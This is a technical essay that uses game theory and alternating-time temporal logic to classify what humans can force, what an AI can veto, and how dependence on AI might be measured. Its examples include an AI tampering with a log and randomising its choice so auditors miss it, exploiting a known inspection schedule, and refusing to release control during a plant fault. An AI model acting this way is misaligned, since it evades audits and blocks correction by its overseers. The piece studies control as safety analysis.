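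A single table that is not determined can be enough to leave both sides without a winning strategy. For any such table, and for any Borel goal that is neither always nor never met, Bordais and colleagues construct a game where this happens even though every other local table is determined. But not every game with such a table has an undetermined outcome. If a sample audit comes first and a full inspection of all logs always follows, humans can force "we eventually find the change" even though the audit's table is not determined.

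### Randomised choices

Suppose human auditors draw m of the k logs at random, with every selection equally likely. There are C(k, m) possible selections, and C(k−1, m−1) of them include any given log, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The auditors therefore find the change with probability C(k−1, m−1)/C(k, m) = m/k, whichever log the AI has changed.

The AI can hold them to that figure by picking its log at random with equal chances, so that any m of the k logs contain the change with probability m/k. If humans inspect three logs out of ten, they can guarantee a 30% chance of finding the change, and the AI can guarantee that they don't get more. The chance that both sides can guarantee in this way is the *value* of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite table of this kind has a value when both sides may randomise.

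When the two sides play a finite table once, its value is 1 if humans can force φ and 0 if the AI can block φ. If φ is undetermined, the value is strictly between 0 and 1, because humans can give φ some chance against every column by playing each of their options with some probability, and the AI can do the same for ¬φ. The value can be close to either end of that range. It is 1% if humans inspect one log out of a hundred, and 99% if they inspect ninety-nine.

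The AI gains nothing by knowing how likely each log is to be inspected. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), the defender commits to a randomised inspection plan, and the adversary then picks the best target against it. But the draw itself has to stay secret. If the AI can read the inspection list or predict the random numbers used to make it, the AI can always change a log that nobody will open, and so can veto the outcome.

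In the same paper, some inspectors cannot audit some targets, for example because they lack the expertise or the authority. If no human auditor can check a particular log, the AI can block discovery by changing that log. The value is then zero, however many other logs the auditors inspect.

Choosing each log with equal probability is best for the AI only when the logs are alike. In *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023), a hider chooses among boxes that differ in how long they take to search and how likely one search is to reveal the hider. One natural strategy for the hider is to set the probabilities so that all boxes are equally attractive to the searcher at the start. The same idea applies to the audit. Suppose there are two logs and one inspection, and opening the first log always reveals a change there, but opening the second reveals one only half the time. The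 AI should then pick the second log twice as often as the first, which lowers the chance of detection from 1/2 to 1/3.

A small chance of discovery may still deter someone. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who receive a payment if they misreport but pay a penalty if an audit catches them. If the penalty is ten times the payment, auditing one report in ten reduces the expected gain from misreporting to zero. But deterrence depends on preferences, which a game form leaves out, and it is not obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI.

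### Winning with probability 1, or almost

Repetition can raise the chance of success without ever guaranteeing it. De Alfaro and colleagues show this with two snowball games, and Bordais and colleagues use games with the same structure.

In *left-or-right*, player 1 throws a snowball at one of two windows, and player 2 stands behind one of them. If the snowball misses, they play again. No fixed plan guarantees player 1 a hit, because for any such plan, some sequence of positions avoids every throw. If player 1 instead chooses the window by tossing a coin each time, each throw hits with probability 1/2. The chance that the first n throws all miss is 1/2^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so player 1 eventually hits with probability 1, although an endless run of misses remains possible.

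In *hide-or-run*, player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home, while player 2 has a single snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 waits or throws. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home. If player 1 runs while player 2 throws, the snowball hits and player 1 loses. If player 1 hides while player 2 throws, the danger is over. If player 1 hides while player 2 waits, they play another round.

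Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability p in each round. If player 2 throws in some round, the chance that player 1 is running then is at most p. If player 2 never throws, player 1 will eventually run and get home. Player 1 therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − p, and can bring this as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough p.

No strategy gets player 1 home with probability 1. If player 1 never runs, player 2 can wait forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which player 1 runs with positive probability, and player 2 can throw in that round. Improving the chance of getting home also lengthens the wait. If player 1 runs with probability p = 0.01 in each round, the chance is 99% but the average wait may be a hundred rounds. With p = 0.001, the chance is 99.9% and the average wait may be a thousand rounds.

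If both sides have to use fixed plans, the goals of both games are undetermined. Player 2 cannot prevent a hit in the first game, because player 1 might throw at the right window. Player 2 also cannot stop player 1 from getting home in the second, because player 1 may be hiding at whatever time player 2 has fixed for the throw. Yet both games have value 1. The relation between classes and values holds for a single play of a finite table but fails when play can go on forever.

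These distinctions depend on simultaneous moves. *A survey of stochastic omega regular games* explains that winning for certain, winning with probability 1 and winning with probability as close to 1 as desired are equivalent in turn-taking games without chance. The problem in hide-or-run also can't arise if every local table is determined, because both players then have optimal strategies in games about reaching a target, according to *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021).

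### How often does the class arise?

One way to estimate how common undetermined outcomes are is to fill in tables at random. Take an n by n table and toss a fair coin for each cell to decide whether it yields φ or ¬φ. A given row is full of φ with probability 2^−n, so the probability that at least one of the n rows is full of φ is 1 − (1 − 2^−n)^n. The probability of a column full of ¬φ is the same. By regularity, the two cannot occur together, so the probabilities add up, and the probability that φ is undetermined is

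2(1 − 2^−n)^n − 1.

| Options on each side | Probability that φ is undetermined |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 98% |

When each side has two options (n = 2), only matching pennies and its mirror image are undetermined, out of sixteen possible tables. As the number of options grows, complete rows and columns become rare, so almost every outcome is undetermined.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that each cell is as likely to yield φ as not, so we can't conclude from them that humans and AI systems with many options can hardly guarantee anything. If each cell instead has a one in ten chance of yielding φ, the AI can block φ in almost all tables with ten options on each side, and φ is undetermined in 1.4% of them. With a hundred options on each side, φ is again undetermined in more than 99% of tables.

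More importantly, people design institutions deliberately. They add an emergency stop or a manual override because it works whatever else happens, and each such option creates a complete row. Adding one such row to a random table is enough to let humans force φ. Cells in a real table are also related to one another. Whether an inspection finds the change depends on whether it includes the right log, which gives the audit its regular pattern.

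Institutions may leave outcomes undetermined by design. Das and colleagues cite Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Checking every claim is costly, so the agency audits only a fraction of applicants. In their model, the agency chooses its audit probabilities in advance, taking into account how applicants will respond. The random tables show only that complete rows and columns are unlikely to appear by accident when there are many options.

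### A fact about control or an effect of the model?

The "undetermined" class arguably reflects the model more than the world, because it exists only when the model requires simultaneous, unrandomised choices and guaranteed outcomes. It disappears if one side can see the other's move. It also disappears from a finite table if we allow randomised choices and classify probabilities instead of events. Let v be the value of the table and consider the goal "φ has a probability of at least t". Humans can force this goal if t is at most v, and the AI can block it if t is greater than v, so it is never undetermined. For example, if humans can audit three logs out of ten, they can guarantee a 30% chance of finding the change, and the AI can prevent any higher chance.

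On the other reading, the class reflects a real limit on control. The modeller doesn't choose whether the auditors know which log the AI has changed. If they don't know, and the AI doesn't know which logs they will check, neither side can guarantee the result. Randomising doesn't change this, because a 30% chance of finding the change leaves a 70% chance of missing it.

The second reading seems right wherever both choices are hidden, while the first is right about models that treat moves as simultaneous only for convenience. If a human operator reads each action an AI proposes and then approves or rejects it, a simultaneous table misrepresents the situation and may make outcomes look undetermined when they aren't. An analyst therefore has to check what each side can observe or predict before it chooses. This may be harder with an AI than with a person. The AI may have access to the auditors'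 schedule, which would give it a veto. Humans may also be able to run a copy of the AI to predict which log it will change, although this fails if the AI picks the log at random or the copy behaves differently.

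## How are the classes computed when events unfold over time?

A single table covers one exchange of choices. Recovering from a fault usually takes several exchanges, and what humans can force at the start depends on what they and the AI can do later. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) covers whole sequences of events. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) introduced it in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* to check computer systems that must work whatever their environment does. Enqvist and Goranko (2022) note in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* that ATL and coalition logic appeared independently, and that ATL amounts to coalition logic with long-term operators added.

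### Next, eventually and always

An ATL model is a graph of states with a table of choices at each one, like the graph games of Bordais and colleagues. A strategy tells a coalition what to choose at every point. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ holds at a state if C has a strategy that makes ψ true of every course of events that can follow, whatever everyone else does. The condition ψ can take these forms:

- Xφ ("next"): φ holds at the next state.
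- Fφ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later state.
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later state.

Another operator, "until", expresses goals such as "the hospital has power until the grid is back". Coalition logic's [C]φ is the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ.

The opposite of "φ eventually happens" is "φ never happens", so the AI blocks Fφ by forcing G¬φ. The tests for the four classes become:

| Class of "φ eventually happens" | Formula |
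|---|---|
| Humans can force | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Fφ |
| AI veto | ⟨⟨H,A⟩⟩Fφ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬φ |
| Undetermined | ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩Fφ ∧ ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬φ |
| Out of reach | ¬⟨⟨H,A⟩⟩Fφ |

Engineers have sometimes tested joint reachability when they needed a guarantee. Alur and colleagues cite the verification of a memory protocol for the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer. The protocol was meant to prevent any processor from being shut out of a memory cell forever. The engineers used an older logic without coalitions, so they could state only that all the processors together can always give a processor access. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access no matter what the others do.

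### Working backwards from the goal

To find the states from which humans can force "φ eventually happens":

1. Start with the set W of all states where φ holds.
2. Add every state from which H has a choice that leads into W whatever A does.
3. Repeat step 2 with the larger W until it adds nothing new.

The procedure must stop if there are finitely many states. The final W is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round would leave it unchanged. According to *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008), control theorists call the states that pass the test in step 2 the *controllable predecessors* of W.

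If a state enters W in round n, humans have a choice there that leads only to states from earlier rounds, so they can reach φ in at most n moves. Their choice depends only on the current state, not on how they reached it. The same computation can be used for deadlines, because after n rounds W contains exactly the states from which humans can force φ within n moves.

From a state outside the final W, the AI can respond to every human choice in a way that keeps events outside W. But it may have to see the human choice first, so we cannot conclude that it can block φ. Laroussinie and colleagues found that an earlier published analysis of ATL had made this mistake by treating one side's lack of a strategy as a strategy for the other side.

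The AI's ability to block φ needs its own computation, which starts with the set V of all states where φ fails. It removes from V every state from which the AI has no choice that keeps the next state in V whatever H does, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The AI can avoid φ forever from any state that remains in V.

An ordinary graph search computes joint reachability. It starts again from the states where φ holds, and in each round it adds every state with at least one cell that leads into the set. Let J be the resulting set. Humans can force φ from states in W, the AI has a veto in states in both V and J, and φ is out of reach from states outside J. φ is undetermined in states in neither W nor V.

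### A manual takeover

In this invented example, an AI runs a plant that has developed a fault. Humans can ask for manual control or leave the repair to the AI.

| State | Who chooses | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | humans | request control (go to Requested); delegate (go to Delegated) |
| Requested | AI | release control (go to Manual); hold it (return to Fault) |
| Manual | humans | repair (go to Repaired); wait (stay in Manual) |
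| Delegated | AI | repair (go to Repaired); idle (return to Fault) |
| Repaired | nobody | stay in Repaired |

For humans, W starts with Repaired. Round 1 adds Manual, and round 2 adds nothing. From Fault, humans can move only to Requested or Delegated, and the AI can send them back to Fault from either state. Humans can therefore force a repair only from Manual, where they have control, or from Repaired, where the plant is already repaired.

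For the AI, V starts with the four unrepaired states. Manual drops out, because humans can make the repair from there. The other three remain, since the AI can always return to Fault by holding control or idling, and both human options at Fault lead to states in V.

For the two together, round 1 adds Manual and Delegated, and round 2 adds Fault and Requested. Together they can therefore reach Repair from Fault, but the AI can block it, so Repair is an AI veto there. No state is undetermined, because only one side chooses at a time.

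Alur and colleagues give a similar example, in which a train asks to enter a railway crossing and a gate controller grants, denies or delays the request. Neither the train nor the controller can ensure on its own that the train enters, but together they can.

Now suppose that a request always transfers control, so that Requested leads to Manual whatever the AI does. Round 1 adds Manual, round 2 adds Requested, round 3 adds Fault and round 4 adds Delegated. Humans can now force a repair from every state, and from Fault they need at most three moves. They have to request control at some point, because if they only delegated, an AI that kept idling could prevent the repair forever.

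Delegation is harmless here because an idle AI returns the plant to Fault. If idling instead left the plant in Delegated, humans could still force a repair from Fault, but once they delegated, the AI could veto the repair.

ATL can express this difference by placing one operator inside another. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F repaired means humans will be able to force a repair in every state that can arise. At Fault, the formula is true if idling returns the plant to Fault and false if it doesn't. The weaker formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F repaired means humans can keep that ability. It is true in both versions, because humans can choose not to delegate.

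### Assuming that the AI eventually gives way

Humans could also force a repair in the original graph if we assumed the AI would not refuse forever. Alur and colleagues call such assumptions *fairness constraints*. Under *strong fairness*, an AI that gets infinitely many chances to release control must release it infinitely often. Humans can then keep requesting control until they get it.

*Weak fairness* only rules out ignoring an option that stays continuously available from some point on. It doesn't help here because the AI can release control in Requested but not in Fault. Each return to Fault interrupts the option, so the AI may refuse every request. Alur and colleagues find the same for the train, which can force its way in under strong fairness but not under weak fairness.

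Even strong fairness sets no deadline, so the AI could refuse a thousand times before cooperating. Strong fairness also assumes that the AI eventually cooperates, which presupposes part of the answer if the question is whether humans need its cooperation.

### How much computation this takes

Checking whether a formula holds in a given model is called *model checking*. Alur and colleagues show that for ATL, this takes time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of cells in all the tables (nine for the takeover graph) and ℓ is the length of the formula. The problem is PTIME-complete, which means it can be solved in polynomial time and is at least as hard as any other problem that can.

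Joint reachability is probably easier to check than forcing. To check joint reachability, a computer can look for a single path to the goal, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. To check forcing, it also has to consider every way the AI might respond.

But the tables can be very large. If twenty operators and twenty AI components each have two options, a single state has 2^40 cells, about 1.1 trillion. Laroussinie and colleagues therefore study models that replace the tables with rules, such as "if operator 1 requests control and component 3 releases it, go to Manual". This shortens the description, but even one backward step is hard, because it requires deciding whether the humans have a combination of choices that leads into W whatever the AI components choose.

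Model checking with such rules is Δ₃ᴾ-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer could solve it in a polynomial number of steps if it got instant answers to questions of the form "does one side have a choice that works against every choice by the other?" No known algorithm answers all such questions in polynomial time. In another format, each option is a set of permitted next states, and the next state is the one that all the chosen sets share. Model checking is then Δ₂ᴾ-complete, a lower level at which the questions have the simpler form "is there a solution that can be checked quickly?"

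The number of states can also grow very quickly. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a plant give more than a billion combinations. *Symbolic* algorithms avoid listing them by describing whole sets of states with formulas, and the tool MOCHA does this for ATL. This often helps, but not in the worst case.

ATL\*, a more expressive version of the logic, allows free combinations of temporal conditions, such as "if humans request control infinitely often, they get it infinitely often". Model checking for ATL\* takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but polynomial in the size of the model if the formula's length is bounded.

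*Satisfiability* is the question of whether a formula is true in at least one model. A designer could list the powers that humans and the AI should have and ask whether any system could provide them. For example, no system lets humans force an eventual repair while letting the AI prevent it forever. Enqvist and Goranko prove that deciding satisfiability takes at most doubly exponential time for a logic that extends ATL, so the same limit applies to ATL.

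### What current tools handle

*ATL\*AS* (2025) presents a tool for checking ATL\* formulas and compares it with MCMAS-SL[1G], a checker for a more expressive logic. In a test where processes compete for a shared resource, the new tool is faster with three or more processes, and up to four orders of magnitude faster on larger models. This is partly because it handles a simpler logic.

Other work looks for strategies that people could follow. A *natural strategy* is an ordered list of if-then rules with a limit on its total length. For the plant with guaranteed transfer, one such list is "if you have control, repair; if there is a fault, request control; otherwise wait". Existing checkers try every list, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the length limit.

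In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to propose a strategy and a conventional model checker to test it. They built a collection of 4,211 small models with formulas to check, and report 92% accuracy with the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B. Their examples have up to 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 agents.

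The checker tests every proposed strategy, so an accepted one proves that humans can force φ in the model. If the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist, so a failed search doesn't show that the AI has a veto. To show a veto, one could run the same search for an AI strategy that ensures φ never happens, and separately check that φ is jointly reachable.

Strategies also use up resources. In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) specify how much each action uses and give each agent a budget that it cannot refill. They mention delivery drones, whose planned route may look feasible until one adds up the battery charge each manoeuvre uses. Similarly, a repair crew might have a strategy that would force a repair if resources were unlimited, but run out of fuel or spare parts before finishing. Model checking takes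 polynomial time if the budget and the length limit are fixed, but is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if they can vary.

### When humans cannot tell which action works

The backward algorithm assumes that humans always know which state they are in. Suppose one of two circuit breakers has tripped, and the same alarm sounds in either case. Resetting the tripped breaker restores power, but resetting the other one causes permanent damage. In the table for this invented example, the rows are possible states, not choices by the AI.

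| | Humans reset breaker 1 | Humans reset breaker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaker 1 has tripped** | power restored | permanent damage |
| **Breaker 2 has tripped** | permanent damage | power restored |

Each state has a reset that works, so the algorithm adds both states to W in round 1. But humans don't know which reset to use.

The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, in which an agent takes the same action in situations it cannot tell apart. But if breaker 1 happens to have tripped, the uniform strategy "reset breaker 1" succeeds even though the humans would be guessing. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) therefore distinguishes weak uniformity, under which this strategy counts, from *strong uniformity*, under which a strategy must work from every starting state that looks the same to the humans. Only strong uniformity gives humans a guarantee, and under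 it they cannot force power to return.

Now add an AI that knows which breaker has tripped and can light one of two lamps before the humans act. Together they can restore power if both treat the lit lamp as marking the tripped breaker. Humans cannot force this alone, because the AI may light the wrong lamp. But the AI cannot block it, because humans might ignore the lamp and pick the right breaker. Restoration is therefore undetermined, and the AI has no veto even though humans need its information to be sure of success.

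Memory can help when information is limited. Suppose resetting the wrong breaker does no harm and the alarm continues. Humans can then reset one breaker and, if that fails, the other. They have to remember which one they tried, because a strategy based only on the current alarm would repeat the same reset forever.

Alur and colleagues also require the members of a coalition to be able to observe whether their goal has been met. This seems stricter than necessary. In the harmless version, humans could restore power by resetting both breakers even if they couldn't see whether it was back.

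*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) gives the cost of ATL model checking under each combination of information and memory:

| | Full information | Limited information |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategies use only the current state** | PTIME-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| **Strategies may use the whole history** | PTIME-complete | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves the result in its title by building games that simulate a computer. An algorithm that could analyse all these games could also tell whether any given program runs forever, which no algorithm can do.

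*Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) explains that the backward method no longer works directly, even for strategies without memory, because it picks an action for each state separately, whereas a uniform strategy needs one action for all the states that look alike. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to guess a uniform strategy, delete every transition it would never use, and check whether the goal holds on all the remaining paths. The same paper extends this method to formulas about updates to a model, where the checker must first work out an update's effects because they can change which strategies a coalition has.

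*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) finds that the problem stays Δ₂ᴾ-complete if memory has a fixed bound, but is undecidable if strategies can use any finite amount. An analyst can therefore check whether humans have a strategy that tracks at most ten different situations, but no general method can check whether they have one that uses any finite amount of memory.

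How hard the classes are to compute also depends on whether the humans share what they see. Alur and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable for players who cooperate with different information, but solvable in exponential time for a single player. If all the operators see the same screens and act together, H can count as a single player. If each crew sees only its own station and the crews cannot talk, no algorithm solves the general problem. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) gives an algorithm for some cases, including *hierarchical* information, where the players can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. A chain of command in which all reports go upwards would have this structure.

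Limiting what the AI knows can turn an AI veto into an undetermined outcome, as keeping the inspection list secret does in the audit. But it cannot let humans force the outcome, because their strategy would have to work against every move the AI could make, including those it would make only by luck.

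## Does a shift between classes measure dependence on the AI?

If humans could once guarantee an outcome and can now get it only if the AI cooperates, they seem to have become dependent on the AI. Whether we can measure their dependence by counting such outcomes depends on what dependence means. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact, have had a theory of dependence since the 1990s.

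### Dependence theory

In *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) set out to explain agents' interactions in terms of what the agents need from one another. Later authors follow Castelfranchi in defining x as dependent on y if x has a goal that y can achieve and x cannot. This dependence gives y power, because y can influence x by offering or refusing help.

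*DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) illustrates the theory with a laboratory of five researchers. One of them, a telecommunications expert, can write a paper on that subject without help, but also has to review an article on signal processing, which only a colleague can analyse. That colleague has to review an article on telecommunications, so the two can trade reviews. This is *reciprocal dependence*, in which two agents need each other for different goals, and it leads to exchange. In *mutual dependence*, they need each other for the same goal, which leads to cooperation.

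Both researchers also want to review an article on software engineering, but nobody in the laboratory can analyse it. Sichman still labels them "dependent" for this goal, because the label means only that an agent has a plan but cannot carry it out alone. Under the four classes, the review would count as out of reach, which seems better because there is nobody to depend on.

The four classes capture the theory's core condition, since humans cannot secure an outcome alone if it is an AI veto or undetermined. The condition that the other agent can achieve the goal is harder to match. If it means that the AI can force φ by itself, humans don't depend on the AI for a fast restoration, because the AI can't produce one without them. Sichman's looser version requires only that the other agent can facilitate or prevent the goal. Under that version, humans depend on the AI for fast restoration and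 for every other AI veto that they want.

The idea of dependence fits undetermined outcomes less well. The AI can neither guarantee that the auditors of the activity logs will find its change nor prevent them from finding it, so it would be odd to say that they depend on the AI to find it.

The theory also applies only to goals. In the power failure, "blackout" is classed as an AI veto, but humans who don't want a blackout don't depend on the AI to get one. A game form leaves out preferences, so someone has to add a list of the outcomes that matter.

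Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* defines dependence in terms of preferences. In their definition, i depends on j for a choice if it is the best choice j could make from i's point of view. Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but each wants the other to stay silent. If both stay silent, each does the other a favour.

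Turrini argues in *Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence* (2011) that this version still requires that i be unable to achieve the goal, because i does not control j's choice. But that is a weaker condition. Suppose humans in the power failure care only about whether power returns. It is never worse for them if the AI supplies the plan, and it is better if they have decided to follow it. By Grossi and Turrini's definition, humans therefore depend on the AI for the plan, even though they can restore power manually whatever the AI does. The four classes are closer to Castelfranchi's original definition on this point.

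The version with preferences also captures whether either side has a reason to cooperate, which joint reachability leaves out. In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, Grossi and Turrini let coalitions force outcomes only if their members depend on one another reciprocally. Turrini proves that such reciprocity exists exactly when the outcome would be an equilibrium after some exchange of control over the players' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both suspects would stay silent if each could decide what the other says. If the AI needs nothing from humans, no such exchange gives it a reason to cooperate.

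### Ability, belief and habit

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, apply the theory to humans and machines. They distinguish *objective dependence*, which holds whether or not anyone knows it, from *subjective dependence*, which is what agents believe they depend on. People may rely on a system that can't do a job they could do themselves.

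The four classes concern objective dependence, so we can't infer them from how much people use an AI. Operators who follow the AI's plan after every fault can still force the outcome "restored" if they are able to restart the grid by hand. If they have forgotten how, they can no longer force that outcome, even if they never use the AI.

Falcone and Castelfranchi add that agents who don't know they have a power don't really have it. Coalition logic doesn't require this knowledge, but their condition suits emergencies better, because a manual procedure that nobody remembers is of little use in one. A modeller can apply the condition by leaving forgotten procedures out of the table.

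They also count an agent as dependent when its own means are merely less convenient. By that standard, humans depend on the AI to restore power even when they can do it by hand, because the manual restart is slow. The four classes can capture this dependence only if the outcome is described more specifically, for instance with a deadline.

### The dependence share

Fix a list of outcomes that matter and give each a positive weight for its importance. Let F be the total weight of the outcomes humans can force, V the weight of the AI vetoes and U the weight of the undetermined outcomes. The *dependence share* is

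(V + U) / (F + V + U).

The dependence share is the fraction of jointly reachable outcomes that humans cannot force. It is undefined if no outcome on the list is jointly reachable. The share is the sum of a veto part, V / (F + V + U), and an undetermined part, U / (F + V + U). No published work appears to define such a measure.

Suppose the crews who knew how to restart the power grid by hand have retired and nobody has replaced them. People can still try a manual restart, but it no longer works.

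| | AI supplies the plan | AI withholds the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attempt a manual restart** | continued blackout | continued blackout |
| **Humans follow the plan** | fast restoration | continued blackout |

Humans can no longer force "restored", because both rows contain a blackout. The AI can block it by withholding the plan, but the two sides can still reach it together, so it is now an AI veto.

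| Outcome | With manual skill | Without manual skill |
|---|---|---|
| Power is restored | humans can force | AI veto |
| Fast restoration | AI veto | AI veto |
| Slow restoration | humans can force | out of reach |

If the list contains only "restored" and "fast", with equal weights, the share rises from 1/2 to 1. That matches the intuition that humans have become more dependent.

Real skills usually fade gradually. A crew may succeed 99% of the time, then 80%, then hardly ever, but strictly speaking it could not force success even at 99%. Falcone and Castelfranchi use two thresholds to handle this. An agent has a power if its chance of success is above the higher threshold and lacks it if the chance is below the lower one. Between the two, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power. The simplest way to adapt the classes is to put the threshold into the outcome, as in "power returns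 with a probability of at least 95%".

A table of moves records the class of each outcome before and after a change. The moves differ in what they mean for humans:

| Move | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can force → AI veto | humans lose a guarantee and the AI can now prevent the outcome | crews forget how to restart the grid |
| Humans can force → out of reach | humans lose a guarantee and the AI cannot replace it | the last spare transformer fails |
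| Out of reach → AI veto | an outcome becomes possible if the AI cooperates | an AI designs a new drug |
| AI veto → humans can force | humans learn to do without the AI | the AI's restart plan becomes a printed manual |
| Undetermined → AI veto | the AI gains the ability to prevent the outcome | the AI gets access to the inspection list |

In the last case, the total share doesn't change, because humans couldn't force the outcome before either. Only the veto part rises, so the two parts need separate figures.

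### Two futures with the same share

Suppose a list has twelve equally weighted outcomes. Humans can force six of them, and the other six are out of reach even with the AI's help, so the dependence share is 0.

In one future, an AI makes all six previously unreachable outcomes possible but can veto each of them, and humans can still force everything they could force before. In another future, the AI gains a veto over three outcomes that humans could force, and nothing else changes.

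| Move | New possibilities | Lost guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stays "humans can force" | 6 | 3 |
| Humans can force → AI veto | 0 | 3 |
| Out of reach → AI veto | 6 | 0 |
| Stays out of reach | 0 | 6 |
| **Dependence share afterwards** | 6/12 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

The shares are equal, but humans lose an ability only in the second future. Dividing by all twelve outcomes instead of the reachable ones makes the measure worse, because the figures become 6/12 and 3/12, and the future in which humans lose nothing appears to have more dependence. In one sense it does, since humans can have more things only if the AI agrees, but that is different from losing an ability they had.

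The share can even fall when humans lose an ability and gain nothing. If humans can force six outcomes and an AI can veto six others, the share is 0.5. If one of the outcomes humans can force and three of those the AI can veto then become impossible, the share falls to 3/8, or 0.375. Everyone is worse off, but the lower share makes humans look more independent.

New possibilities can also do harm. People may build hospitals around a treatment that only the AI can supply, and they would then suffer more from its withdrawal than if they had never had it. If they give up older treatments, those outcomes will move from "humans can force" to another class, and the table of moves will include the loss. If they only come to care more about the new treatment, its weight changes but its class doesn't, and a table with fixed weights can't show that. An analyst who suspects such a change should compare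 the old weights with the new ones.

### When humans lose their own veto

The share has another limitation. After the crews retire, power returns only if the AI supplies a plan and humans follow it. Suppose engineers then connect the AI to the switchgear, so that it can carry out its plan itself and human operators can't override it.

| | AI restarts the grid | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attempt a manual restart** | fast restoration | continued blackout |
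| **Humans leave it to the AI** | fast restoration | continued blackout |

"Restored" was an AI veto before the connection and is still one afterwards, so the share stays at 1. But before the connection, humans could also keep the power off by not following the plan, and now they can't. In the control profiles, restoring power has gone from needing both sides to being the AI's decision.

Humans have a *veto* over a jointly reachable outcome φ if they can force its opposite, [H]¬φ. The changes for the grid are as follows.

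| Outcome | With manual skill | Without manual skill | AI controls the switchgear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power is restored | humans can force; no human veto | AI veto; human veto | AI veto; no human veto |
| Fast restoration | AI veto; human veto | AI veto; human veto | AI veto; no human veto |
| **Dependence share** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The human veto matters even though everyone normally wants the electricity restored, because a crew repairing a damaged line has to be sure that the line stays dead. The veto also matters for bargaining. Sichman describes dependence and social power as two sides of the same relation, so a human veto over something the AI wants is a form of power over the AI. If humans and the AI both want the electricity restored, they depend on each other until the switchgear is connected, after which only the humans depend on the AI.

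Humans can gain a veto by becoming less capable, though. They gained one over "restored" when the crews lost their skill. Before that, the AI could guarantee restoration by supplying the plan. Without that skill, humans can ensure a blackout by insisting on a manual restart that is bound to fail. So an increase in human vetoes has to be interpreted together with the class of the outcome.

It is better to keep the list of goals as it is and record the human veto separately. Adding the opposite of each outcome to the list would make a lost veto count as a lost guarantee, but it would hide the loss of manual skill. For the grid, the list would become "restored", "blackout", "fast" and "not fast", and the share would be 2/4 with manual skill, 2/4 without it and 4/4 once the AI controls the switchgear. The share stays at 2/4 when manual skill is lost because the new ability to guarantee a blackout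 offsets the lost ability to guarantee restoration.

### Institutions that need people

The loss of a human veto is central to what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call *gradual disempowerment* in *Position*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI systems replace human labour and thought in these roles, the reason to serve people weakens, even if there is no sudden takeover and no AI seeks power.

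The four classes can represent part of this. Let φ be "the state can pay its bills". Without AI, humans decide whether φ holds. Once the state can't run without AI but still needs human workers, φ is an AI veto, and humans can also block it, for example by a general strike. When AI systems can do all the work, φ is still an AI veto, but a strike no longer has an effect. If φ is the only outcome on the list, the dependence share goes from 0 to 1 at the first step and stays at 1 at the second. By the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, the second step, not the first, removes the state's incentive to look after its citizens.

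The classes can't represent the incentive itself. Treating all humans and all AI systems as two coalitions is also a severe simplification. A strike by all humans would stop almost any institution today, but it would be hard to organise. If a few people own and can direct the AI systems, "all humans" can still force many outcomes, even though most humans have no say.

Some critics consider that last case the likelier danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI might lead to extreme concentration of power, but finds the separate argument that all humans could lose power much less convincing if the AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what the people responsible for them intend. The author can imagine this happening even with aligned AI, but guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.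 The critique also questions why handing decisions to AI should be bad at all, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might decide better.

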